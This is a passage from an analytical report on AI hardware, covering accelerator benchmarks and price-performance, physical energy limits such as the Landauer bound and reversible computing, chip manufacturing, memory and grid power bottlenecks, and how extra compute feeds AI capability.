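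Amazon's result depends heavily on price. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports only a 4 percent lead in performance, and the GB300 started its replies sooner, so nearly all of Trainium3's advantage per dollar must come from its lower cost. Epoch's high ratings for the TPU v6e and Trainium2 call for the same caution, because Epoch counts what Google and Amazon pay to have these chips made, while the price of an NVIDIA chip includes NVIDIA's profit. Avoiding that profit is a one-time saving that doesn't improve the next generation of chips.

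AMD has concentrated on memory. *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026) reports that the MI455X has 432 gigabytes, compared with Rubin's 288, and that AMD says it beats Rubin's published result on DeepSeek R1 by up to 30 percent. The test did not account for how long each request waited, which favors a chip built for large batches. The result shows that AMD can match NVIDIA in bulk work, but not that it can do so for agents that need fast responses.

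Nobody can test the announced successors yet. In March 2025, NVIDIA scheduled Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027 and Feynman for 2028. Ibarra and colleagues expect Feynman to be a much bigger change than Rubin, with stacked dies. Rubin can run kernels written for Blackwell, but engineers will have to rewrite many of them for Feynman. Early Feynman results could therefore understate what the hardware can do, as the first Blackwell results did.

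### Wafer-scale, hard-wired and other unusual designs

Most alternative designs are meant to avoid fetching data from separate memory. Groq's accelerator keeps its data on the chip and moves it at 150 terabytes per second, about 19 times as fast as the B200's external memory. Cerebras also keeps data on the chip, which is the size of a dinner plate and cut from a whole silicon wafer. In 2025 the independent tester Artificial Analysis measured the model Llama 4 Maverick generating about 2,500 tokens per second for one user on Cerebras, compared with about 1,000 on NVIDIA's Blackwell.

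The drawback of wafer-scale chips is their limited memory. A third-generation Cerebras wafer holds 44 gigabytes, so Kimi K3 would need 25 wafers even in Rubin's compact format, not counting space for users' caches. Better software also lets ordinary GPUs reply faster. SemiAnalysis reports that TileRT, which compiles all the steps of text generation into one continuous kernel, reached 500 tokens per second for one user on a single B200 server, about three times as fast as a GB300 rack with conventional software. Wafer-scale chips do lead in speed, but these tests did not measure energy per token, which matters more than speed to a company short of electricity.

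The start-up Taalas goes further and builds the weights of one model into the chip's wiring. In February 2026 it reported its own figure of about 17,000 tokens per second for one user with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was already more than a year old. Hard-wired chips could make a finished model extremely cheap to run, but each new model needs a new chip, which takes months to manufacture. An AI that designs chips and runs on this kind of hardware would fall behind the best available model while its chip was being made.

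Optical links send data between chips as light. NVIDIA claims that switches with built-in optics use 3.5 times less power for their connections than conventional switches. If those connections took 10 percent of a data centre's power, the saving would be about 7 percent of the total. Optical links could bring a bigger benefit by joining hundreds or thousands of accelerators as closely as copper cables join 72 in a rack, but the power figure doesn't measure how much faster a language model would then run.

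Chips that compute inside or right beside memory have shown large energy savings in tests on small tasks. IBM's NorthPole has small blocks of memory next to its arithmetic units. In IBM's 2023 tests, it recognised 25 times as many images per unit of energy as a GPU made with comparable 12-nanometre technology. But the chip holds only 224 megabytes, so the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example would need more than 300 of them, and sending data between them would use up some of the energy saved.

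### Has AI-assisted design changed the trend?

The sales figures show no sign that AI has had a strong effect on recent chip designs. Epoch calculates that the GB300 offers 37 times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's P100 from 2016. That is growth of about 49 percent a year over nine years, the same as the average across all chips from 2023 to 2025. Two chips make a rough baseline, but a strong effect should have made recent growth faster than before.

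Google has used AI-generated layouts in its TPUs for several generations, but placement is only one of many steps in chip design. Agents that can write and test a whole accelerator appeared only in 2026, too late to have designed Rubin or Jalapeño, which had already reached tape-out. After correction for numerical precision, Rubin does 1.7 to 2.2 times as many operations per rated watt as the B200, a larger gain than the B200's 1.6 times over the H100. But Rubin used a new TSMC process, which the B200 did not, and that could explain the whole difference.

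AI's effect is easier to see in the software that runs on existing chips. The company doubleAI used its AI system, Maxwell, to speed up a DeepSeek model on B200s. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and better results than every comparable published GB300 system. If customers get similar gains, such software will be worth as much as a new generation of chips, without requiring a fab. These gains can't continue indefinitely on the same chip, though, because its memory bandwidth and peak arithmetic speed are fixed.

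Even a large effect of AI on hardware progress would take years to show up in Epoch's data. Suppose AI raised the growth in performance per dollar from 49 to 75 percent a year. After two years, average performance per dollar would be 38 percent above the old trend. But an ordinary gap between product generations left it about 40 percent below trend during the 18 slow months before Blackwell. A single good or bad product cycle could therefore hide the change, and analysts would need data from at least two generations of chips designed with 2026 AI agents to distinguish it from normal variation.

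## How far chips are from physical limits

Physics sets a minimum for the energy that ordinary computing needs, however good AI becomes at designing chips. Chips made with today's type of transistor could probably become about 100 times as energy-efficient as they are now. In theory, efficiency could improve about a millionfold before chips reach the Landauer limit, the least heat a computer can give off when it erases a bit. At the recent pace of improvement, a hundredfold gain would take about 14 years and a millionfold gain about 41.

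### Where a chip's energy goes

Almost all accelerators use CMOS, the standard transistor technology, in which electric charge on a piece of circuit stands for a 1 or a 0. Charging and discharging that piece turns CV² of energy into heat. C is the capacitance (how much charge the circuit holds per volt) and V is the supply voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter.

Transistors also leak current while they are idle. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that 80 billion transistors, the number in an H100, would leak 520 watts if they were an older type, but only about 0.01 watts if they were a newer, low-leakage type. Leakage still limits how far chips can lower their voltage, because transistors are hard to switch off completely at very low voltages. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. Ho and colleagues cite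 an argument that they need at least 0.5 volts in practice, and lowering the voltage that far would only halve the energy needed to switch a transistor.

Wires now account for much of a chip's heat. Smaller transistors hold less charge, but a millimetre of wire holds about as much as it did in 2007. Charging and discharging that millimetre at 0.7 volts takes about 0.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* that switching one advanced transistor takes only 30 to 50 attojoules (millionths of a picojoule). Sending one bit along a millimetre of wire therefore takes as much energy as switching 2,000 to 3,000 transistors.

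According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, moving a 16-bit number across the chip takes nearly 10, and fetching one from external memory takes about 80. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, Stanford's John Hennessy (2026) uses older data with a wider gap, in which a 16-bit multiplication takes 1.1 picojoules and one memory access takes 1,300 to 2,600.

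Specialists disagree about how much this matters in a working data centre. The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025) records a workshop at which Vivienne Sze of MIT said that moving data uses much more energy than computing. William Dally of NVIDIA said that most of the energy now goes to computation. Both can be right, because batching divides the energy of each fetch among many users. For a single user, the 80 picojoules far exceed the energy used for arithmetic, but in a batch of 300, each user's share is about 0.27 picojoules, less than twice the energy used for arithmetic.

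### The Landauer limit

Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 either way. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy, a measure of disorder, has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, this means that the cell gives off heat of at least kT ln 2. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is:

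1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The physicist Rolf Landauer published this result in 1961, and *The Shared Prosperity Internet* (2026) cites an experiment that confirmed it. Ordinary arithmetic constantly erases information. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and keeps only the 4. Nobody can tell from the 4 whether the inputs were 2 and 2 or 1 and 3.

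NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt site full of Rubin GPUs list 700 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second, or 0.14 picojoules per operation. Comparing this with the Landauer limit requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes ten. An 8-bit operation takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one, which loses eight bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. At ten bits, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation, and Rubin uses about five million times as much. Forethought started from slightly different numbers and found a factor of about three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, which it gives as roughly six.

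Ten erasures is a very low count for a real circuit, because almost every gate in a multiplier discards information. Ho and colleagues describe a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders, and an 8-bit one needs about four times as many of each. If Rubin erased 300 bits per operation, it would use only about 170,000 times the minimum energy.

Heat also causes errors. The chance that random thermal motion flips a bit is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. At the Landauer energy, that chance is one half. A chip with the H100's transistor count and clock rate could still make hundreds of errors a second at 40 kT, but would practically never make one at 100 kT. Mamaluy and colleagues therefore put the practical minimum for reliable logic at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules per switch. Today's best transistors use 75 to 125 times that, so the energy used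 by the switch itself could fall about a hundredfold. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so chips that run them could go below this minimum.

Cooling a chip lowers its Landauer limit, but refrigeration takes at least as much energy as this saves. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that works at −269 °C and needs an estimated five times the minimum energy. The Landauer limit is about 72 times lower at that temperature than at room temperature, but even an ideal refrigerator would use 71 joules to move each joule of heat up to room temperature, which exactly cancels the advantage. Cold chips might get closer to the room-temperature limit, but their total energy use, including refrigeration, can't fall below it.

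### How much room CMOS has left

Forethought estimates that about two of its six orders of magnitude are available within present chip technology. It took that figure from Ho and colleagues, so the two sources count as one estimate.

Ho and colleagues estimate the limit on chips' energy efficiency by adding the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires. They assume that an ideal 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules each, and charges the same number of wires. They also set ranges for the wires' length, capacitance and voltage, and draw values at random from all the ranges many times. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. A multiplier's energy grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 16-bit operations is a sixteenth of that, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴. This is 207 times the H100's efficiency,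 and one standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

Rubin has already closed part of this gap. NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per Rubin GPU in some of its comparisons, which puts the chip a factor of 120 to 240 below the limit, depending on the precision.

In this model, wires limit energy efficiency more than transistors do. With middle values for every parameter, chips could perform about four times as many operations per joule if transistors were the only limit as they could if wires were the only limit. An H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, and the assumed range for future chips is 12.5 to 190 nanometres. Designers can't simply space the wires further apart to lower their capacitance, because signals would then have further to travel in each clock cycle.

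Better chip design could also contribute. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 has about ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as the multiplier needs. The extra transistors handle control and other functions, and removing all of them would provide at most one of the two orders of magnitude. AI agents could start on this design work soon, whereas shorter wires and lower voltages require research on manufacturing processes, which is slower.

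Ho and colleagues count only the short wires inside the arithmetic units and leave out external memory, so a whole accelerator would probably stop improving earlier than their model suggests. But they also leave out optical links, analogue circuits and computing inside memory, all of which might get around the limit.

Mamaluy and colleagues think better digital switches alone won't be enough, because one digital multiply-and-add involves thousands of switching events. They propose analogue circuits that replace these with a few charge transfers, and set a target of 0.001 to 0.1 picojoules per operation. They describe this as 100 to 10,000 times better than today's systems, which they put at 10 to 100 picojoules. The target is only 1.4 to 140 times better than Rubin's peak efficiency. Real workloads run below peak, so the actual room for improvement lies between those two estimates.

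Smaller transistors will provide only part of the gain. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's new sub-1-nanometre process is up to 70 percent more energy-efficient than the 2-nanometre process IBM announced in 2021. That is about 11 percent a year, and a 100-fold improvement would take nearly nine 70 percent gains. At the National Academies workshop, Dally said that most of the gains from shorter number formats had already been made. He expected more from sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero.

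### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could go below it. Landauer thought this was impractical, because a record of every step would soon fill the memory. His colleague Charles Bennett found a solution in 1973. As Quanta Magazine explains, the computer runs a calculation forward, stores the answer and then runs the calculation backward, which clears the working memory without erasing anything. This takes twice as long, although Bennett later found a faster method that uses slightly more memory.

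The circuits also have to change, because an ordinary CMOS gate throws away its charge every time it switches. A reversible chip raises and lowers the voltage gradually and returns most of the charge to the power supply. Slower changes mean smaller currents, which heat the wires less. At half the clock speed, each operation wastes about half as much energy, so the chip draws about a quarter of the power. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the start-up Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that two such chips can do the work of one full-speed chip for half the power. Using more, slower chips suits AI because its arithmetic is easy to divide among them.

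The main economic obstacle to reversible chips is the cost of the extra chips needed. Ho and colleagues put the 2023 price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. Replacing it with two half-speed reversible chips, each at the same price, would save $1,500 in electricity but cost another $30,000. Reversible chips would make sense if manufacturing became much cheaper, or if a company could buy plenty of chips but no more power.

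Reversible circuits also pose engineering problems. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a program for converting ordinary circuits into reversible ones, explains that charge has no path back to the supply unless the circuit also reverses the calculation. A gate that doesn't do this loses the full switching energy, not just the much smaller Landauer minimum. Reversing the calculation requires extra lines, extra steps and outputs that nobody needs.

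The power supply has to be extremely efficient too. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) points out that about as much power flows into a reversible chip as into an ordinary one, and the saving comes from the energy the supply recovers. If the supply lost 10 percent of that energy on each cycle, the chip could never cut energy use by more than a factor of ten.

About a dozen research programmes have built test chips with circuits of this kind. Vaire's Ice River was the first to put reversible logic and an energy-recovering supply on the same chip, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Vaire reports a 50 percent energy saving in initial tests (Kahn 2025, *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI*), an improvement that ordinary chips make in about two years. The company expects all computation to be reversible within 15 years,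 but a 50 percent saving on a test chip is weak support for that forecast.

### From distance to years

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a rate for estimating how long it would take to close these gaps. At 1.4-fold a year, a hundredfold gain takes 13.7 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 1.4). If AI doubled the rate of progress, each year would bring two years' improvement, a 1.96-fold gain (1.4²).

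| Rate of progress | Gain per year | Two orders of magnitude | Six orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 1.4-fold | 13.7 years | 41.1 years |
| Twice as fast | 1.96-fold | 6.8 years | 20.5 years |
| Four times as fast | 3.84-fold | 3.4 years | 10.3 years |

These times assume a steady rate of improvement all the way to the limit, although gains usually get harder to find near one. If a new generation of chips came out every two years, the rate in the bottom row would require each to be nearly 15 times as efficient as the last, compared with about twice on the recent trend. Most of the six orders of magnitude would also require replacing CMOS, and past progress within CMOS is a poor guide to how long that would take.

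Mamaluy and colleagues cite a US Department of Energy roadmap whose goals are a hundredfold gain in ten years and a thousandfold gain in twenty. The twenty-year goal works out to the same 1.4-fold gain a year.

### What the limits leave open

All these limits concern the energy used per operation, not how much a model achieves with each operation. An algorithm that answers the same question with a tenth of the operations saves as much energy as a chip that is ten times as efficient. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year, and at that rate a hundredfold gain would take just over four years.

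Forethought estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, compared with about six for chips. It assumes that training an AI as capable as a top human expert takes 10²⁹ operations, whereas a person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴, a gap of five orders of magnitude. The other seven are a guess at how much more efficiently than the brain an algorithm could learn, given better data and a design free of biological constraints. The software estimate is much less certain than the chip estimates because no known law sets a minimum number of operations for learning something.

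*Photons = Tokens* (2026) calculates that a language model uses 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times the thermodynamic minimum energy for each token. This ratio is much larger than the one for logic gates, which use 10³ to 10⁶ times the Landauer energy, mainly because a token takes about 10¹² operations. At the paper's typical energy per token, the minimum would be enough to erase only about 6 to 60 bits. No model could plausibly choose a good next word with so little computation, so most of the gap between current energy use and this minimum can't be closed.

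The limits also don't determine how many chips people build. Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could support about 100,000 times as much chip production, if AI's share of electricity also rose a hundredfold. Ho and colleagues calculate that CMOS chips at their efficiency limit could perform about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations in a year if they used as much energy as the world did in 2021. That is roughly ten billion times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

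## From finished design to working data centre: manufacture, memory and power

An accelerator design sent to the fab today would probably take about a year to reach data centres, and most of its production run would come later. AI could save some of that time, mainly in testing, but it can do little to speed up the months of wafer processing. In 2025 and 2026, shortages of packaging, memory and electricity also limited how many accelerators companies could deploy.

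### From tape-out to a working rack

A mask shop first turns the finished design into masks. The fab then builds the circuits on a silicon wafer, one layer at a time. Machines deposit films a few atoms thick, implant elements such as boron to control where current can flow, and polish the wafer flat before the next layer. A leading-edge chip needs thousands of these steps and up to a hundred layers, according to Arena Magazine's *Teaching sand to think*. A fab can process many wafers at once, but each layer has to wait for the one below it, so extra machines do little to shorten the three or four months it takes to process a single wafer.

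The factory then tests the wafer and cuts out the working chips. For most accelerators, TSMC mounts the logic die and stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC calls this chip-on-wafer-on-substrate packaging, or CoWoS. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, in regular production the logic die is made about 16 weeks before shipment and packaged about eight weeks before shipment.

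A new design takes longer than a repeat order because engineers have to test the first chips before they commit to thousands more. For Jalapeño, the wait for the first chips and the planned tests add up to about 14 months, nearly as long as the project took to reach tape-out. NVIDIA has more practice, and CoreWeave published results from early Rubin samples nine months after tape-out.

The finished accelerators need a building with power and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of GPUs takes one to two years to build. xAI built its Colossus site, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, which suggests that much of the usual time is avoidable. Owners normally start construction long before the chips exist, so the waits for the building and the chips overlap, and only the longer one delays the project.

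The table gives recent durations. *The IEA Weighs in* takes the waiting times for memory, transformers and turbines from a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation.

| Step | Recent duration | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Masks, wafers and first packages for a new design | About 6 months (Jalapeño) | Little, except by preventing a failed first version |
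| Laboratory and reliability tests | About 8 months (Jalapeño) | Fault-finding and choice of tests, but not the time under stress |
| Repeat production, from logic die to shipment | About 16 weeks | Scheduling, and the share of chips that work |
| High-end memory | 1–2 years | The share of chips that work |
| Large data centre | 1–2 years | Planning now, construction if robots improve |
| Transformers | 2–3 years | Little until factories expand |
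| Gas turbines | 5 years | Little until factories expand |
| Grid connection | Often several years | Technical studies and control of demand |

### New designs, new processes and new fabs

A new chip design for an existing manufacturing process needs new masks but no new machines, so AI-designed chips could arrive fairly often, even if each one takes a year to reach users.

A new process usually needs new equipment as well as research. Epoch AI estimates that substantially upgrading a fab takes about two years. ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines, and the fab then has to install them and raise its yield, the share of chips that work. The two years don't include the time engineers need beforehand to develop the process.

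Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of three to five. Planning and permits come before construction, which took about two and a half years for American fabs built between 2010 and 2020 and about three for TSMC's fab in Arizona. US federal environmental reviews averaged four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch AI expects them to matter less under the current government. AI could prepare the applications quickly, but officials and courts would still have to decide on them.

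Spending more shortens this time only partly. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that companies can expand fab capacity substantially in just under two years at normal cost. If they expand faster, it assumes that the extra cost rises with roughly the fourth power of the growth rate, compared with the square for ordinary equipment and buildings. Doubling the growth rate would then multiply the extra cost by about 16 instead of four. *GATE* assumes the higher exponent because the supply chain depends on many specialised machines and chemicals.

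### Packaging, then memory

In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic production. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on output. Phones and PCs use most of the advanced logic, so AI companies could get more of it by outbidding phone makers. Since they already bought nearly all of the packaging and memory, they could get more of those only if suppliers expanded.

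Packaging was scarcest in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC raised its CoWoS packaging capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and the shortage eased. This suggests that a supplier can clear some bottlenecks within a year or so when it is sure customers will pay.

Memory has been harder to supply. Each new accelerator uses more of it (288 gigabytes in NVIDIA's B300, compared with 141 in the H200), and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory in quantity. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. By May 2026, all three suppliers had practically sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers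 had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines. Advanced logic could run short next, because Rubin and other new accelerators are moving to 3-nanometre processes.

These shortages make saving memory more valuable than shrinking logic dies. Memory made up 63 percent of component spending by late 2025 and logic dies only 13 to 14 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares*. Making a logic die 10 percent smaller, about the reduction OpenAI's models achieved for Jalapeño's matrix engines, would save little more than 1 percent of component costs. It would not let the company build more accelerators while memory limited production. A design that delivered the same throughput with 10 percent less memory would allow 11 percent more accelerators from the same memory supply. AI agents could help reduce memory use without a new memory factory,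 for instance by designing circuits that compress the key–value cache, as VerTQ does.

### Electricity and the grid

In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the IEA projected that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double the current level. The agency warned that this growth is straining grids and equipment supply chains, and called for urgent investment in grids (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). It counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts (Morales, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026), which roughly equals Britain's peak demand, according to a Chinese news report (Eastmoney, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*, 2026). In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak, though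 developers will not build all of them.

Grid operators must check that the network can carry a large new load, and may need to add lines and transformers before they can connect it. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026), lists grid connections, new transmission lines, transformers and turbines among the bottlenecks, alongside memory and advanced packaging. Worldwide, projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including wind farms and batteries as well as data centres, are stuck in connection queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*.

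Part of that wait comes from rules rather than missing equipment. The IEA estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connection terms could let operators connect up to 1,600 of those gigawatts in the near term. For example, a data centre might get power sooner if it agreed to use less during peak demand. Long AI training runs and overnight chip simulations can usually be paused, but a service that answers users' questions cannot easily stop.

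Some American developers plan to avoid the queue by burning gas on site. This can also be delayed, because orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* calculates that, to be reliable, a site needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand, partly because AI servers can change their power draw by more than half within a second. Companies have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power, but only 5.6 gigawatts were under construction when *The IEA Weighs in* appeared.

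The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. That is growth of about 25 percent a year (3^(1/5) ≈ 1.25), down from 50 percent in 2025. If chips keep becoming 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, that electricity could support compute growth of about 1.75-fold a year (1.25 × 1.4). But by Epoch AI's count, compute sales are growing 2.5-fold a year. Chips would have to double in efficiency every year to sustain that growth within the IEA's projection. Otherwise, either compute growth will slow or data centres will use more electricity than the IEA expects.

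A shortage of power makes efficient chips more valuable. Replacing accelerators with ones that do twice as much computation per watt can double a site's output without a larger grid connection. Older buildings may need new wiring and cooling first, since the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects a further fourfold rise by 2027.

### A ceiling on compute by 2034

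In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt estimate how much compute the industry could supply if demand and investment were not limiting factors. They conclude that manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to allow more than 10³⁶ FLOP of cumulative compute by 2034, because the industry cannot find and train enough skilled people to expand faster. They still consider a large expansion plausible.

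Current production gives a sense of how high this ceiling is. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts the yearly supply of AI chips at roughly 10²² FLOP per second of peak performance, equivalent to about five million of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Running at full speed for a year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds), those chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Suppose this was the supply in 2025, sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, and every chip runs at its peak from the start of the year it is sold. By the end of 2034, the chips sold from 2025 onward would together have performed about 3 × 10³³ operations, roughly 1/300 of the ceiling.

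Reaching 10³⁶ would take about fivefold growth every year. The estimate therefore leaves ample room for current growth to continue and rules out only much faster growth. Other production forecasts also vary widely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses an earlier estimate that the number of AI chips could grow 1.3- to 2-fold a year, which gives between 7.4 million and 144 million chips in 2030.

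Capable AI could raise the ceiling, because the ceiling depends on a shortage of skilled people. AI could do engineers' work, such as planning factories, diagnosing faults and teaching new technicians. But it could not install a lithography machine or replace a broken pump, so the shortage would shift from engineers to people who do manual work.

### Whether long waits slow investment

Long construction times also affect how quickly companies are willing to spend. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that AI companies are unlikely to scale up a thousandfold in one step, because overestimating the returns would be ruinous. They are more likely to grow by a factor of ten, see what the new systems earn, and then decide whether to grow again. Each step takes longer than the one before. A company can rent a small number of GPUs almost immediately and buy $1 billion worth in about half a year. Spending $10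 billion to $30 billion may require a very large data centre and a power plant, which take two to three years to build, and spending $300 billion may require new fabs.

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait for it. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

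The sales data show no such slowdown yet, and the IEA expected the largest technology companies to raise their capital spending by 75 percent in 2026, from over $400 billion in 2025. Companies have committed money well before seeing the returns, and the offers to finance SK Hynix would shorten the wait for memory. Epoch AI itself points out that investors might learn enough from benchmarks to decide whether to invest before a system is in use. Still, data centres have become too expensive for companies to fund from their own balance sheets alone. Lenders and shareholders may be less patient than AI companies, so the argument could matter more in the next few years than it has so far.

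A slowdown in total chip supply would not necessarily hold back the largest models immediately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that a single AI company owns 10 to 40 percent of the world's data-centre AI chips at any one time. A leading company can outbid its rivals for chips, or shift chips it already has from serving customers to training and research. According to the report, chip shortages are therefore unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, if investment continues.

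### How fast a better chip spreads

Once a better accelerator is on sale in large numbers, it can quickly come to dominate the world's compute. Suppose that companies buy 100 units of compute this year, that yearly sales have been growing 2.5-fold, and that nobody has retired any chips. They bought 40 units last year, 16 the year before and 6.4 the year before that. The whole series adds up to about 167 units:

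100 / (1 − 1/2.5) = 166.7

This year's purchases make up 60 percent of the world's total compute (100 ÷ 166.7), and the last two years' purchases make up 84 percent. If a new design took over all sales from the day it shipped, it would provide 60 percent of the world's compute within a year. More realistically, a design that won half of the first year's sales would provide 30 percent. Retiring old chips would raise these shares.

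Production of a better chip can also grow quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom doubled its shipments of TPU compute in a single quarter, to the equivalent of two million H100s.

Most of the delay in this part of the hardware loop therefore comes before volume production. During the 14 months between Jalapeño's tape-out and the expected end of its reliability tests, yearly compute sales would grow 2.9-fold on the recent trend. A delayed chip misses purchases made in the meantime, but the following year's will be larger. On the same trend, the latest year's chips make up 60 percent of total compute. If compute sales grew only 1.75-fold a year, as the electricity calculation suggests they might, that share would be 43 percent.

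### Could robots build the fabs?

Robots that could build and run fabs would complete the chip production loop. Forethought argues that, in principle, twice as many robots could build twice as many factories, chips and further robots. If the robots also improved, each doubling would be faster than the last. Scarce raw materials could slow this, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. Forethought thinks this loop has an 80 percent chance of accelerating, leaving aside human limits such as regulation.

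The argument works only if robots can double everything that a fab needs, and lithography machines are the hardest part. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, according to *Article VI AI chip production monitoring* from If Anyone Builds It. If robots doubled the number of fab buildings but ASML's output stayed the same, the fabs would have to share the same supply of EUV machines. Before the loop could run without people, robots would also have to be able to make those machines, along with their lenses, mirrors and lasers.

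Robots would also need the fabs' practical knowledge. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by someone who spent over three years building AI systems for fabs, estimates that even AI with general human abilities would raise the growth rate of manufacturing by only 20 to 30 percent. Production of advanced chips would grow by 17 to 18 percent a year instead of 14, doubling in a little over four years instead of five. The author admits to guessing from personal experience, and companies keep much of the relevant information secret. The estimate also fits the near future better than a world in which robots do all the work.

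*Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* points out that the semiconductor industry has grown faster than the world economy for decades, but never explosively. But in that time, nobody could double the number of experienced engineers in a year. Forethought's case depends on removing that limit, and no robot has yet come close to doing so in a leading-edge fab.

AI chips used only about 12 percent of advanced logic capacity in 2025, so accelerator production could in theory grow about eightfold without a new logic fab, if phone and PC makers gave up their share. Packaging plants, transformer factories and data centres would have to expand to use those chips, and robots could help to build them long before they could build an EUV machine. Memory production would be harder to expand, because memory makers also need ASML's EUV machines.

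## What more computing power adds to AI capability

AI companies can use extra accelerators to train larger models, run more experiments, run more copies of a model, or let each copy reason longer or faster. All four can help AI do research. But better chips account for only about a sixth of the current growth in effective compute, and most of the acceleration that researchers measured in 2026 seems to have come from better software and more chips.

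### Four uses for extra compute

The evidence that more computing power improves AI capability is strongest for larger training runs. Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers track this stage by the pretraining loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Loss has fallen fairly predictably as developers used more compute, although each reduction takes more compute than the last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade.

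Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that Anthropic's researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't account for the next stage, reinforcement learning, which also needs accelerators. In that stage, models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

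A larger training run helps AI research only once it has produced a better model, which takes months. Extra experiments help sooner, because researchers improve software by trying ideas and seeing which ones work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress depends on research labour, from people and AI, and on compute for experiments:

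rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

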